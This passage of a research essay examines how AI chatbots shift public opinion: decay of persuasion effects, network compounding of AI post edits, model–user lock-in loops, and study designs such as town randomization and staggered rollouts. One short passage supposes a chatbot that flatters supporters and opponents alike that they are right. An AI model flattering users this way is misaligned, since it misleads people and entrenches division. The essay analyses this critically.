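Some effects fade faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats talked with a chatbot for five minutes, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. The conversation about Republicans made participants feel warmer towards them, but most of that effect had gone within a week. Other effects do not seem to fade over short periods. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) analysed data from 400 participants and found that a chatbot that led people to reflect on the limits of their own knowledge raised their intellectual humility.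 The increase was as large after 14 days as immediately afterwards. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot's influence on moral judgments was still present after two weeks, but the study had only about 50 participants, and its two-week result (p = 0.043) excludes two outliers.

The larger studies with longer follow-ups deserve more weight, and they support the sceptics' claim that most of a single conversation's effect on a political opinion is gone within a month. But the remainder seems to last much longer. In the first month of the 2025 experiment, AI's effect halved roughly every three weeks. At that rate, almost nothing would have been left after ten months, but the 2026 follow-up found that 14% remained.

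Both results would fit a curve in which three quarters of each week's 0.1-point gain fades with a half-life of two weeks and the other quarter with a half-life of one year. This curve leaves about 40% of an effect after one month and 14% after ten. In the example, it gives an effect of about 0.4 points in a six-week trial and 2.1 points in the long run. The long-run effect is much smaller than 7.6 points but nearly six times the trial's result, and most of it comes from the quarter that fades slowly.

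This is only an illustration, since two measurements from different experiments cannot determine a curve with three unknowns. The interval around the ten-month result is also wide, with between 3% and 26% of the original effect remaining, which would put the long-run effect at very roughly 1 to 4 points. The AI in these experiments was also trying hard to persuade, unlike most chatbots in everyday use, so the example uses only the shape of the decay from them, not the size of the effect.

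People also talk to chatbots more than once. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. A second conversation that mostly repeats the first one's arguments may only restore the part of the effect that had faded. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes a dataset that could help answer this question. Its participants discussed one topic, such as climate change or health misinformation, with the same AI model over four weeks, and the researchers recorded how persuaded they were after each session. Four weeks of data can show whether later conversations add to earlier ones, but not whether the effect continues to grow after a year.

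Follow-ups can also make persuasion appear to fade when it has not, because both the treatment and control groups continue to encounter AI and the news. Suppose support for a proposal is 50% among people who had an AI conversation and 40% in the control group. Then suppose that over the next ten months the control group comes across the same arguments elsewhere, and its support rises to 48%. The difference has shrunk from 10 points to 2, although nobody who was persuaded has changed their mind back. Researchers can check for this by looking at each group's average over time as well as the gap between them.

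If an organiser has assembly members vote an hour after using a persuasive chatbot, the vote may reflect the full shift of 12.9 points, of which only about 2 would last. A trial can therefore overstate the lasting effect of one session while understating the effect of years of ordinary use.

### Effects that appear only later

An opinion can also change after the survey is over. In a sleeper effect, a message persuades more later than it did at first, because people forget their reason for discounting it sooner than they forget the message itself. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) offers tentative evidence of something similar with AI. Some participants argued against their own political position while an AI produced eloquent arguments for the position they really held. The exploratory results suggest that these participants became better at seeing the other side's perspective, but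 only after a delay. The AI's arguments may have held back a change of mind at first, and participants may then have forgotten those arguments faster than the ones they had written themselves. The sample was small, and the group without AI was too small to provide a reliable baseline.

Effects that take years to appear are harder to study. Felton notes that starting social media as a young teenager may have longer-lasting consequences than starting as an adult, and most trials recruit adults. The same is probably true of AI, but nobody can have measured it yet, because general-purpose chatbots have been in wide use for only about four years. Someone who was 13 when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 will be 18 by late 2027. Until then, surveys of adults leave out people who were that age or younger.

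People who grow up with chatbots might find it normal for a machine to answer a company's phone. Suppose 52% of today's adults support the customer-service law and never change their minds, but only 30% of people who grew up with chatbots support it when they reach adulthood. If those newcomers replace one in sixty adults each year, and the adults who die are as likely to support the law as those who remain, total support falls by about 0.4 points a year. It reaches 48% after ten years and 41% after thirty. Growing up with chatbots could equally make people tired of them, and support would then rise.

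In this example, chatbots never change an adult's opinion of the law, so a trial that gave them to today's adults would correctly find no effect. Thirty years later, about half the participants in a repeat trial would have grown up with chatbots. Random assignment would spread these people across both arms, so the trial would again find no effect, even though support for the law had fallen by 11 points.

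## How influence on individuals adds up or cancels across a population

People pass on some of the views they take up from chatbots. They also adjust to what they think others believe, so when AI changes one person's post, it can alter what her readers regard as normal, and their posts can spread the change further. Some of the change can also return to the AI, because developers train models on people's writing and their ratings of answers. These processes can turn a small effect on each person into a larger change in public opinion or make it fade, and a two-arm trial does not show which has happened.

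### How AI changes what people post

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, measured how language models change the opinions in posts they edit. They gave nine models human-written tweets and one-sentence arguments on 13 disputed topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and school uniforms. They told the models to improve the tweets and turn the arguments into posts while keeping the writer's voice and meaning. Five text classifiers then scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the researchers compared each original with its edited version.

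In almost every combination of model and topic, the model's edits tilted posts towards one side. Google's Gemma 3 12B moved tweets towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, and models from different companies mostly tilted posts the same way. A model's stated opinion correlated only moderately with its tilt (r = 0.41). When asked directly, the models expressed a favourable view of atheism, but they tended to edit posts to be less favourable to it.

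Classifiers alone scored these texts. They matched human labels on 87% of the tweets, but they may also score an upbeat style as support, so some of the average tilt could be a matter of style. The tilt moved in the expected direction when the researchers told models to take on a political viewpoint, which suggests that the scores do track stance.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political proposals. An AI model then wrote another version of each from the writer's rating, bullet points or full paragraph. The writers could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed only 23% of the AI versions and preferred the AI's version to their own 63% of the time. Another 10,017 adults then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI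 had written some of them. Writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident, when they had used AI. Ratings of the AI-assisted paragraphs were also more alike on 22 of the 29 measures.

Someone who reads AI-assisted posts to learn what other people think will conclude that those people are more certain and less moderate than they are. The posts may also change the reader's own opinion. In a follow-up with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.4 points further than human-written ones. The difference was 2.9 points where AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, and undetectable where it had changed little.

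The distortion was hard to remove. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance made no significant difference. Having it write several drafts and choosing the least distorting one roughly halved the added extremity. But that fix makes a developer's product less popular, since writers then preferred the AI's version only 49% of the time instead of 59%.

### From one edit to a changed average

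Tsirtsis and colleagues then calculated how such edits would affect a network of people who read one another's posts. In their model, a person's opinion in each round is a weighted average of her starting opinion, with weight λ, and the posts she reads, with weight 1 − λ, so a stubborn person has a high λ. The AI edits every post before anyone else sees it. In the simplest version, the edit moves each post part of the way towards a fixed point that the AI treats as neutral, leaving a share m of the original distance.

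Suppose opinion on the customer-service law averages 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, the AI's neutral point is 70, and m is 0.9. An edit then moves the average post a tenth of the 20-point distance, or 2 points. If λ is 0.3, readers' opinions rise by 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points in the first round. In the second round, people write posts that are 1.4 points higher on average. Editing keeps 90% of that rise and adds 2 points, so opinions are now 0.7 × (0.9 × 1.4 + 2), or 2.3 points, above their original average. The rise levels off at 3.8 points, almost twice the size of the 2-point edit.

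If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced, as it is between friends who influence each other equally, the result is

long-run shift = one-off edit × (1 − λ) / (1 − m(1 − λ))

The table applies this formula to the same 2-point edit.

| Weight on one's own starting opinion (λ) | Shift after one round | Long-run shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 points | 9.5 points |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
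| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

In this example, opinion ends up moving by less than the edit itself when people's stubbornness, λ, is above about 0.47. Someone who has argued about taxes for years probably has a high λ, and someone who has never considered whether a chatbot may remember her conversations probably has a low one. Compounding may therefore matter more for questions about AI than for old political disputes.

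The researchers simulated opinion change on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users with 1.7 million follower links. They assumed that a random 60% of users had Gemma edit their posts, and applied the edits they had measured for that model. On abortion, the long-run shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the average one-off edit. Networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar patterns.

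The factor of 8.9 is the largest from a range of settings. Under the formula, a factor of 9 would require people to give their own starting opinion no more than a tenth of the weight, although the formula does not strictly apply to a network where some people have far more influence than others. The links and the edits came from data, but Tsirtsis and colleagues assumed the starting opinions, the stubbornness and the averaging rule. They also scattered supporters and opponents at random across the network, although real friends tend to agree. They call for a large study on a live platform. LinkedIn's tool for improving posts was one of their main examples, but the company dropped it in 2026 after more than two years.

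The result would also depend on who uses AI. In a simulation in *Digital Persuasion* (2026), making the most influential users more positive raised the network's average sentiment from −0.39 to 0.09. The same change among less influential users raised it only to −0.34, and among random users it made almost no difference. Choosing AI users at random, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did, would understate the shift if influential people use AI more than others. In American newspapers, the guest opinion writers whose work a detector most often flagged as AI-written were politicians, executives and scientists, which hints that some influential people do use AI more.

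### When models learn from the people they influence

Tsirtsis and colleagues kept the AI the same throughout. But developers keep releasing new models, so opinions that one model has shifted can help shape the next. The fullest study of this loop is *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), which defines "lock-in" as a state in which a set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade.

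In one mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person gathers her own evidence and tells an AI what she thinks. The AI combines everyone's estimates and reports the result back. Each person treats this report as independent evidence, although it already includes her own opinion. She therefore counts her own evidence twice and becomes more confident. The AI then collects these more confident opinions and the cycle repeats.

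The outcome depends on the number of people multiplied by the weight the AI gives each person's opinion and the weight each person gives the AI's. If this product is below 1, everyone's estimate approaches the truth, but if it is above 1, the group becomes ever more certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are just above 0.1.

A chatbot with a billion users will not necessarily lock in errors. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking and knowledge the AI acquires independently of people also work against lock-in. The model also assumes that there is a true answer. A question such as how human a chatbot should seem may not have one, and then only the result about growing confidence carries over.

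Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 agents and an "authority" that could see all the agents' opinions, using OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 Nano for every role. The agents held opinions on four topics from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and consulted the authority. On all four topics, the group converged near one extreme.

People may not behave like the simulated GPT-4.1 Nano agents. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared language models with 391 people who stated their views on topics such as universal basic income, read three messages from peers and then stated their views again. On average, the people moved slightly towards more balanced positions, and the models simulated them poorly even when given detailed profiles of each person. Reading three messages is much less exposure than consulting an authority for 200 rounds,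 so the two results do not contradict each other. But the extremes in the simulation may reflect how GPT-4.1 Nano handles instructions to trust an authority.

The real-world part of the study used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. The researchers extracted the concepts people mentioned and measured the variety of those related to morality, politics or religion. If new versions learn from users and then influence them, this variety should begin to fall faster when the site switches to a newer version. On the main measure, it began to fall faster at all three switches the researchers could test.

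Other results were weaker. Over the whole period, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, the decline after version switches was not quite significant on the main measure (p = 0.07) and was significant on only two of six measures. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they do not know why the drops occurred. New versions also have different abilities, which could change what people use them for without changing what they believe.

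There is separate evidence that models absorb opinions from text. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, report that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4's shifted by 27.2% on political issues after it read texts from the opposing side. But these changes happened within a single session, not through training. Although influence occurs in both directions, nobody has yet observed a particular opinion pass from chatbots to people and back to chatbots through people's text.

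A public-input process can deliberately feed the public's preferences back into a model that influences those preferences. Suppose that, on some scale, a model's default behaviour is at 70 and the public's average preference is at 50. Each year the public moves a tenth of the way towards the model, and the developer, after consulting the public, moves the model halfway towards the public. They meet at about 53. If the developer moves the model only a tenth of the way each year, they meet at 60. The public and the model end up agreeing in both cases, so agreement alone does not show how far each side moved.

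### Cases in which researchers estimated both effects

The best-known example of a population-wide effect that exceeds the direct effect on individuals comes from an American election. Facebook let some users tell their friends that they had voted and see how many others had. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the feature directly produced about 60,000 extra votes compared with a control group that saw no such information, and another 280,000 through users' friends. The total of 340,000 is nearly six times the direct effect. Researchers later replicated the findings in the 2012 presidential election.

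An analysis that counted only the votes of people who saw the feature would have missed more than four fifths of its effect. However, conditions favoured spread because the feature pushed everyone in the same direction, friends could see and copy the behaviour, and one person's vote did not make it harder for anyone else to vote.

The evidence from social media deactivation is thinner. Most trials pay individuals to quit while their friends carry on. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest, in which six weeks off Facebook before the 2020 American election improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations. Felton describes a 2026 trial by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani that asked groups of people to quit together, and reads its results as suggestive evidence that large-scale interventions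 have larger effects per person.

This is probably the Indonesian study that Yaputra (2026) reports in *Survey Reveals Impact of Social Media on Mental Health*. Princeton University and the polling organisation SMRC interviewed 1,502 social media users from 30 provincial capitals in two periods between November 2025 and January 2026. Comparing its results directly with those of Allcott and colleagues would not isolate the effect of scale, because the trials took place in different countries and years.

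Felton also reports that only about 33% of the other group members in the trial by Kuipers and colleagues deactivated their accounts, so the participants at the centre of each group still had many friends online. The trial may therefore have understated the effect of everyone quitting. Tripling the extra effect to allow for this would be a guess, since friends may start meeting in person again only once most of them have quit.

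In economics, the effect across a population can be smaller than the effect on one person. A tuition subsidy for one student lets her earn a graduate's wage. If every student gets the subsidy, the number of graduates grows, their wages fall relative to other people's, and college becomes less attractive. In a model of the American economy by Heckman, Lochner and Taber (1998), whom Felton cites on this distinction, a subsidy raised enrolment much less once wages could adjust. Like the network results, this was calculated, not measured, but the same reasoning applies wherever the benefit to one person depends on other people not having it.

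Some benefits of using AI cancel out when everyone uses it. In a game run by Röttger and colleagues, 802 readers could entrust up to 20 pence to the author of a paragraph, and they entrusted 1.56 pence more to authors who had used AI. If every author used AI, readers would have less reason to prefer any one of them. Röttger and colleagues warn that readers may then learn less about a writer's competence from text, and that employers may already be turning to other evidence. A trial in which only a few people write with AI would therefore overstate how much they would benefit if everyone used it.

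### Do individual trials usually understate the wider effect?

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that trials that randomize individuals probably underestimate effects on society. Such trials leave out what each person passes on to others.

The results of Tsirtsis and colleagues' model always fit this claim. A trial that showed a participant one batch of edited posts would measure the shift after one round, and in every row of the table the long-run shift is larger. This is because the model assumes that people only move towards what they read. It also leaves out competition between writers for readers' attention. The model can show how large the compounding would be if people behaved this way, but it is not evidence that they do.

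The claim is most likely to hold when people copy one another, the influence pushes most of them in the same direction, and one person's change does not block another's. The voting message met all three conditions. The claim can fail when people compete, as students do for graduate jobs, or when they react against an influence they notice. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that such negative feedback can dampen or even reverse an effect.

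Even modest effects can produce a reversal. Suppose 30% of the public ask a chatbot about the customer-service law and their support rises by 4 percentage points, which raises average support by 1.2 points. Journalists then report that chatbots favour the law, and support among the other 70% falls by 3 points, which lowers the average by 2.1 points, for an overall fall of 0.9 points. A trial that gave people the chatbot before the news came out would have found a rise of 4 points.

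Nobody knows how often each case occurs. Few studies have estimated both effects, and researchers tend to look for spread where they already expect it. Opinions about AI probably behave more like voting than like the market for graduates, because one person holding an opinion doesn't stop others from holding it too. An organiser who finds a small access effect can therefore reasonably expect the wider effect to be larger, if AI pushes most people the same way.

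### Influence that leaves the average unchanged

A chatbot that flatters its users may tell both supporters and opponents of a law that they are right. Each group could then become more confident while the average opinion stays the same.

The editing experiments give this some support. Gemma's edits normally tilted posts on abortion in favour of it, but when Tsirtsis and colleagues told the model to take on an increasingly conservative viewpoint, the tilt weakened and then reversed. A chatbot that adapts to each user's politics could do something similar without being told to. Qiu and colleagues expect personalisation to replace one echo chamber for all users with many small ones.

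Different AI tools can also push in opposite directions on the same platform. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated X's "Explain this post" feature, in which the chatbot Grok adds context to a post, and ran it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the position and 4% opposed it. The researchers traced the imbalance to X's instruction to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary, and without that instruction the bias was no longer statistically significant. An AI editor may therefore tilt a person's post one way while the AI explanation shown to her readers tilts it the other. The sample was small, and all the posts dated from 2016.

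Opposing influences would have to be about equal to cancel, and the evidence suggests that this is not the case for general-purpose models. The models from different companies that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested mostly tilted posts in similar directions, and the six models in DeliberationBench had very similar effects on policy opinions. Cancellation seems more plausible for chatbots that adapt to each user.

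AI influence can make people less willing to compromise even when the average opinion stays the same. If half the members of an assembly place themselves at 60 on the law and half at 40, and flattering chatbots move them to 70 and 30, the average is still 50 and half the members still support the law. But if each member will accept proposals up to 15 points from her own view, nobody would now accept a proposal at 50, which everyone would have accepted before. If chatbots had already done this to the whole population, comparing the spread of opinions between an experiment's arms would not reveal it.

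Röttger and colleagues' results suggest how the gap between opposing sides could appear to grow even if nobody's opinion changes. If AI editing makes writers on both sides seem more extreme, each side will think the other's views are further from its own than they are, and may be less willing to bargain.

Opinions could also converge while the average stays the same, as Qiu and colleagues' hypothesis about lost variety implies. If the members at 60 and at 40 all drift to 50, a vote will record broad agreement, and a developer could mistake this effect of shared exposure to AI for a consensus that people reached independently.

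AI can also change which issues people think about. Suppose a government asks people for their biggest worry about chatbots, and 20% say privacy. If AI-written posts keep bringing up privacy, the share might rise to 40% even though nobody has changed their mind about how much privacy they want. The government may then write a privacy law before addressing the other worries.

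## Studies that can reveal population-wide influence

The arms of an ordinary trial differ in whether participants have the AI tool, so the trial detects the access effect but misses any influence the arms share. To detect that shared influence, the baseline shift, researchers have to compare towns, countries or periods that AI has reached to different degrees. These also differ in ways unrelated to AI, so when a comparison can capture more of AI's influence, it is usually harder to be sure that AI caused the difference.

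### Towns with different shares of AI users

In a two-stage randomized trial, researchers randomly choose what share of each community will get a tool, then randomly choose who in each community gets it. Liu and Shaikh (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*, call that share "saturation". Saturation in this sense is narrower than the spread of AI through a whole population and its information sources.

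Researchers could offer a free chatbot that explains a proposed law letting any customer speak to a human being. They would randomly assign each town to one of three groups, in which no adults, one in three adults, or two in three adults get the chatbot.

| Share of the town's adults given the chatbot | Support among people without it | Support among people with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | – |
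| One third | 53% | 55% |
| Two thirds | 54% | 55% |

The access effect is the difference in support between people with and without the chatbot in the same kind of town. It is 2 points where a third of adults have the chatbot and 1 point where two thirds do. The spillover is the difference in support across towns among people without the chatbot. Their support rises from 52% to 54% as more of their neighbours get it. This rise is a small part of the baseline shift, and a trial in only one kind of town would miss it.

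The calculation assumes that people in one town do not influence people in another. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) describes another common assumption, that only the number of treated people in a group matters, not who they are. This second assumption is doubtful for opinions, since a local newspaper editor with a chatbot probably affects more people than a retired neighbour with one.

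An average can also hide spillover. If hearing from chatbot users makes half of a town more favourable to the law and the other half equally less favourable, the average does not change. Liu and Shaikh therefore provide separate tests for the hypotheses that nobody is affected and that the average effect is zero. They also test whether any person's spillover exceeds a limit chosen in advance.

*Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) shows that researchers can measure spillover without a second stage whenever each possible assignment has some chance of occurring. If separate coin flips decide which members of a three-person discussion group get a chatbot, a member without one has a 1 in 4 chance that both of the others have one, and a 1 in 4 chance that neither does. Comparing members without a chatbot in those two situations shows how much the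 other members' chatbots affect them. An assembly organiser could run this version, but she would need many groups.

Town trials need many towns. Suppose support for the law varies between towns with a standard deviation of 5 points, and researchers survey 100 people in each town who don't have the chatbot. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point spillover, they would need about 200 towns with the chatbot and 200 without. Surveying everyone without the chatbot would only cut that to about 100 of each, because the differences between towns would remain. Comparing each town with its own earlier survey would help if those differences are stable.

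*Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026) lists two-stage experiments on cash transfers, school vouchers, help with finding jobs, and loans. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) found convincing evidence of spillover from a large programme to improve school attendance. An experiment on AI would be harder to run because researchers can give people a chatbot but can't take away the ones they already use. Compliance is also a problem when researchers ask groups to give something up, as Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani found when they asked friends to quit social media together.

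Towns may not be the right units to randomize, since much of people's influence on one another now happens online. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend randomizing either whole online communities, as one experiment on Reddit did, or clusters of connected users, a method that social media companies have developed to test their own features. A chatbot company could switch on a new feature for randomly chosen clusters of people who share conversations with one another.

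However researchers draw the clusters, people in all of them read the same national newspapers and hear from the same experts. If AI has changed what those journalists and experts tell the public, it has changed people's answers in every town. The first cell of the table therefore already includes the 12 points between today's 52% support and the 40% there would have been without AI. Felton notes that capturing how institutions adapt to a technology would require a substantial part of a whole country to give it up.

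### Places where AI arrived late or went away

Researchers can't randomly assign AI to countries, but companies and governments sometimes make it available in one place before another, and researchers can then compare the two. Facebook spread in a similar way, opening to Harvard students in 2004 and then to one college after another. The economists Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared students' answers to health surveys at colleges that had Facebook with answers at colleges that did not yet have it, and concluded that its arrival had worsened students' mental health.

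Facebook's college-by-college rollout was a good test for three reasons. Facebook reached a student's friends at about the same time as the student, so the comparison included their influence on each other. Colleges still waiting for Facebook had no access to it. And students on many campuses were already answering a survey about their health. By contrast, ChatGPT opened to most of the world on a single day in November 2022.

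The best-known exception began at the end of March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns and OpenAI cut off users in Italy for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the public activity of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on the code-sharing site GitHub. Kreitmeir and Raschky report that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% over the first two working days and then recovered. This result comes from one measure, whether a programmer published a new software release that day, and only from programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. They found no significant change in the other measures of activity.

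Some Italians also got around the ban and kept access to ChatGPT. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, rose significantly, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out that the programming assistant GitHub Copilot stayed available in Italy. *Beyond Code* (2025) also uses the ban to study programmers, with France or Portugal as the comparison.

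None of these studies measured opinions, and the ban was probably too short to change them. If a week of chatbot use adds 0.1 points of support for a law, as in the half-life example, a regular user in Italy who had stopped for four weeks would be 0.4 points behind a similar user in France who had continued. If one adult in ten had been a regular user, the two countries' averages would have moved apart by 0.04 points, which no ordinary survey could detect. Outages of a few hours can show what people do without a chatbot for an afternoon, but not how years of use have affected their views.

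Countries that permanently block ChatGPT allow a longer comparison, but a less reliable one. *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* (2024) tested 61 web addresses on nearly 125,000 Chinese DNS servers, which translate web addresses into network locations. It found that China probably blocks 14 of them, including ChatGPT's, for which 97% of the replies were false. Yet *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) found that scientists in countries without legal access used ChatGPT more in their preprints than scientists elsewhere. China also has its own chatbots and a censored press, so a difference between Chinese and French opinion would be weak evidence of ChatGPT's influence.

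Blocked countries may still be useful for experiments on individuals. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe a 2019 study by Chen and Yang, who randomly gave Chinese internet users tools for getting around censorship. Access alone did not increase their demand for uncensored news, but access combined with encouragement to read it changed their knowledge and political beliefs. A similar study with chatbots could find an effect of access among people with less earlier exposure, but it would still miss any influence that had already reached the whole country.

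#### Tools that launched in stages

Launches of individual features offer cleaner comparisons. The study closest to public input is *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025). The petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to an AI writing tool in October 2023, eleven weeks before users in Australia. The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in one place from the change in another. For example, if American petitions had become 60 words longer and Australian ones 10 words longer over the same period, the estimated effect would be 50 words. The design assumes that the places would have changed in parallel without the tool, and the researchers checked that they had done so before the launch.

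The tool made the median petition 54 words longer, an increase of 49%. It also made petitions more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.24 to about 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. Raters thought petitions from after the tool arrived were better written and more persuasive. But the share that received at least one comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −6.4 to +1.3.

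In a sense, this is a population-level result, because the tool became available to everyone on the site in three countries and the estimate includes how readers responded to a site full of AI-assisted petitions. A government reading those petitions would see more uniform demands even if people's wishes were as varied as before. But the study compares the site with and without AI writing tools, in countries where people could already use ChatGPT. Corpus and colleagues expected that outside use to be similar in all of them and therefore not to affect the estimates. The design is suitable for studying the site's tool, but the comparison removes any influence of ChatGPT common to Australia and the other countries.

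Google also launched its AI search summaries in stages. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) uses the gap between their American launch in May 2024 and their default launch in the European Union in early 2025 to study visits to Wikipedia. It compares language editions but does not use Spanish as a comparison because many Spanish speakers live in the United States. Opinion researchers would have a similar problem if they used a country whose people read American news as a comparison.

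It can also be difficult to decide when the "before" period ends. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) found that the summaries increased daily comments on Reddit's ordinary forums by about 12%, relative to its adult-content forums. This estimate uses August 2024, when Google expanded the summaries internationally, as the start date. But many Reddit users are American and had been seeing them since May. Using the American launch date gave an increase of about 10%, so the choice made little difference here. It would matter much more in an opinion study whose "before" survey took place after most respondents had started using chatbots.

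A survey that asked the same questions in Europe and the United States throughout 2024 could use the staggered launch to measure how the summaries affected the opinions of people who read them and of people who heard about them from others in the same country. It would miss the effects of chatbots, which were available in both places, and of any change in news that people in both places read.

### Surveys that began before ChatGPT

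To study a whole country at different levels of AI influence, researchers have to compare the country with its own past. They need surveys that asked the same questions before and after late 2022.

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of Swiss adults, one of 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and one of 1,488 in July and August 2023. Both asked whether AI should make decisions such as approving loans, diagnosing illness or releasing prisoners. The share of answers saying that only a human should decide rose from 18.0% to 25.5%, averaged over seven kinds of decision. The share calling a decision by AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9% to 30.1%.

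The study did not give people in the second survey an AI tool, so they resemble a control arm. By then, 96% had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it. On its own, an ordinary two-arm trial in the summer of 2023 would have missed the 7.5-point rise, because both arms would have started from the new, more sceptical level.

The shift towards wariness may also surprise anyone who expects AI to make people more favourable to AI. People may have become warier because they saw a chatbot make mistakes, read worried articles about it, or found the idea of a machine deciding their case more realistic because of ChatGPT. All of these would count towards the baseline shift. Baumann and colleagues say only that the AI boom is "associated with" the change, which is right, because anything else that happened between the surveys could have contributed.

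Two surveys also can't show whether opinion was already moving. With more surveys over time, researchers can use an interrupted time series. They fit a trend to the surveys before an event, extend it past the event, and compare it with later responses.

Suppose a survey asked 1,000 people about the customer-service law every quarter from early 2019 to late 2022, and support followed a straight line. One quarter after ChatGPT's launch, researchers could detect a departure from that line of about 3.5 points. Four years after the launch, they could detect one of about 5 points, because a small error in the estimated slope grows with every quarter. A 12-point shift would still be detectable. This calculation assumes that support would otherwise have kept following the line for those four years, which becomes less plausible as time passes.

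Sudden events are easier to study than gradual ones. ChatGPT launched suddenly, but its use spread over years, with the share of American adults using it more than doubling between 2023 and 2026. If its influence on opinion grew at a similar pace, opinion trends would change slowly, and many other causes could produce the same pattern.

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that political comments on an online platform became more polarized after ChatGPT's launch. The researchers acknowledge that other events of 2022 could also have affected the discussion, including the Supreme Court's abortion ruling in June and the midterm elections three weeks before the launch. To check, they repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had launched on other dates. If a false date produces a similar jump, something other than ChatGPT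 probably caused both. The test can't rule out the effect of an event at nearly the same time as the launch.

The researchers also don't claim that people's beliefs changed. ChatGPT may have helped some people write more forceful comments or changed who commented. Either effect matters almost as much as a change in belief to a government that collects written comments, but a survey better measures what people think.

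### The missing intercept

The nationwide effect that regional comparisons leave out is known in economics as the "missing intercept", after the constant term in the equation of a straight line.

Suppose half of a country's people live in a city, where 60% of adults use chatbots, and half live in the countryside, where 20% do. Without AI, 40% of people in each region would support the customer-service law. Every 10 percentage points of chatbot use in a region adds 1 point of support there, and AI-influenced national news adds 8 points everywhere.

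| Region | Adults who use chatbots | Support for the law |
|---|---|---|
| City | 60% | 40 + 8 + 6 = 54% |
| Countryside | 20% | 40 + 8 + 2 = 50% |

Across the whole country, 40% of adults use chatbots and 52% support the law.

A researcher who knows only the last two columns sees that support is 4 points higher where chatbot use is 40 points higher. She extends the line down to zero use, gets 48% support, and concludes that AI has raised national support by 4 points. The true figure is 12 points. Her slope is correct, but the 48% already includes the 8 points that national news added in both regions.

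Researchers can estimate an effect common to the whole population only from changes over time, because, as *When Does N Buy Precision?* (2026) states, "cross-sectional differences do not identify effects common to all units". The error shrinks with the square root of the number of periods, so halving it takes four times as many quarters of data, however many regions or respondents each quarter includes.

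Economists have looked for ways to estimate effects that comparisons between people miss. Wolf (2021), in *The Missing Intercept*, considers government cheques sent to households. Comparing households can show how much more the recipients spend, but the cheques may also change wages, prices and interest rates for everyone. The comparison leaves out the effect of these changes on spending, which is the missing intercept. Wolf sets out conditions under which the economy responds to extra private spending just as it does to extra government spending. Under those conditions, researchers can estimate the missing intercept from historical evidence on government spending. For cheques paid for by borrowing, he finds a large direct effect on spending and a missing intercept close to zero.

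The missing part is not always large, so it may not be large for AI. Wolf could estimate it because economists had already studied a similar nationwide change. Opinion researchers would need another influence that spreads through a population much as AI does and whose total effect they already know. Researchers still disagree about social media's total effect, so it does not yet meet that second requirement.

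### Setting limits on the shift

Researchers who can't estimate the baseline shift exactly can still work out a range for it. The shift equals the observed change in opinion minus the change that other causes would have produced without AI. Nobody can observe that second change, but people may be able to agree on its limits.

In the Swiss surveys, the share of answers reserving decisions for humans rose by 7.5 percentage points. If a researcher judges that other events would have changed it by between −3 and +5 points over those 17 months without the AI boom, the baseline shift is between 2.5 points (7.5 − 5) and 10.5 points (7.5 + 3). This shift is measured from early 2022, when people already knew voice assistants and recommendation systems, not from a world without AI.

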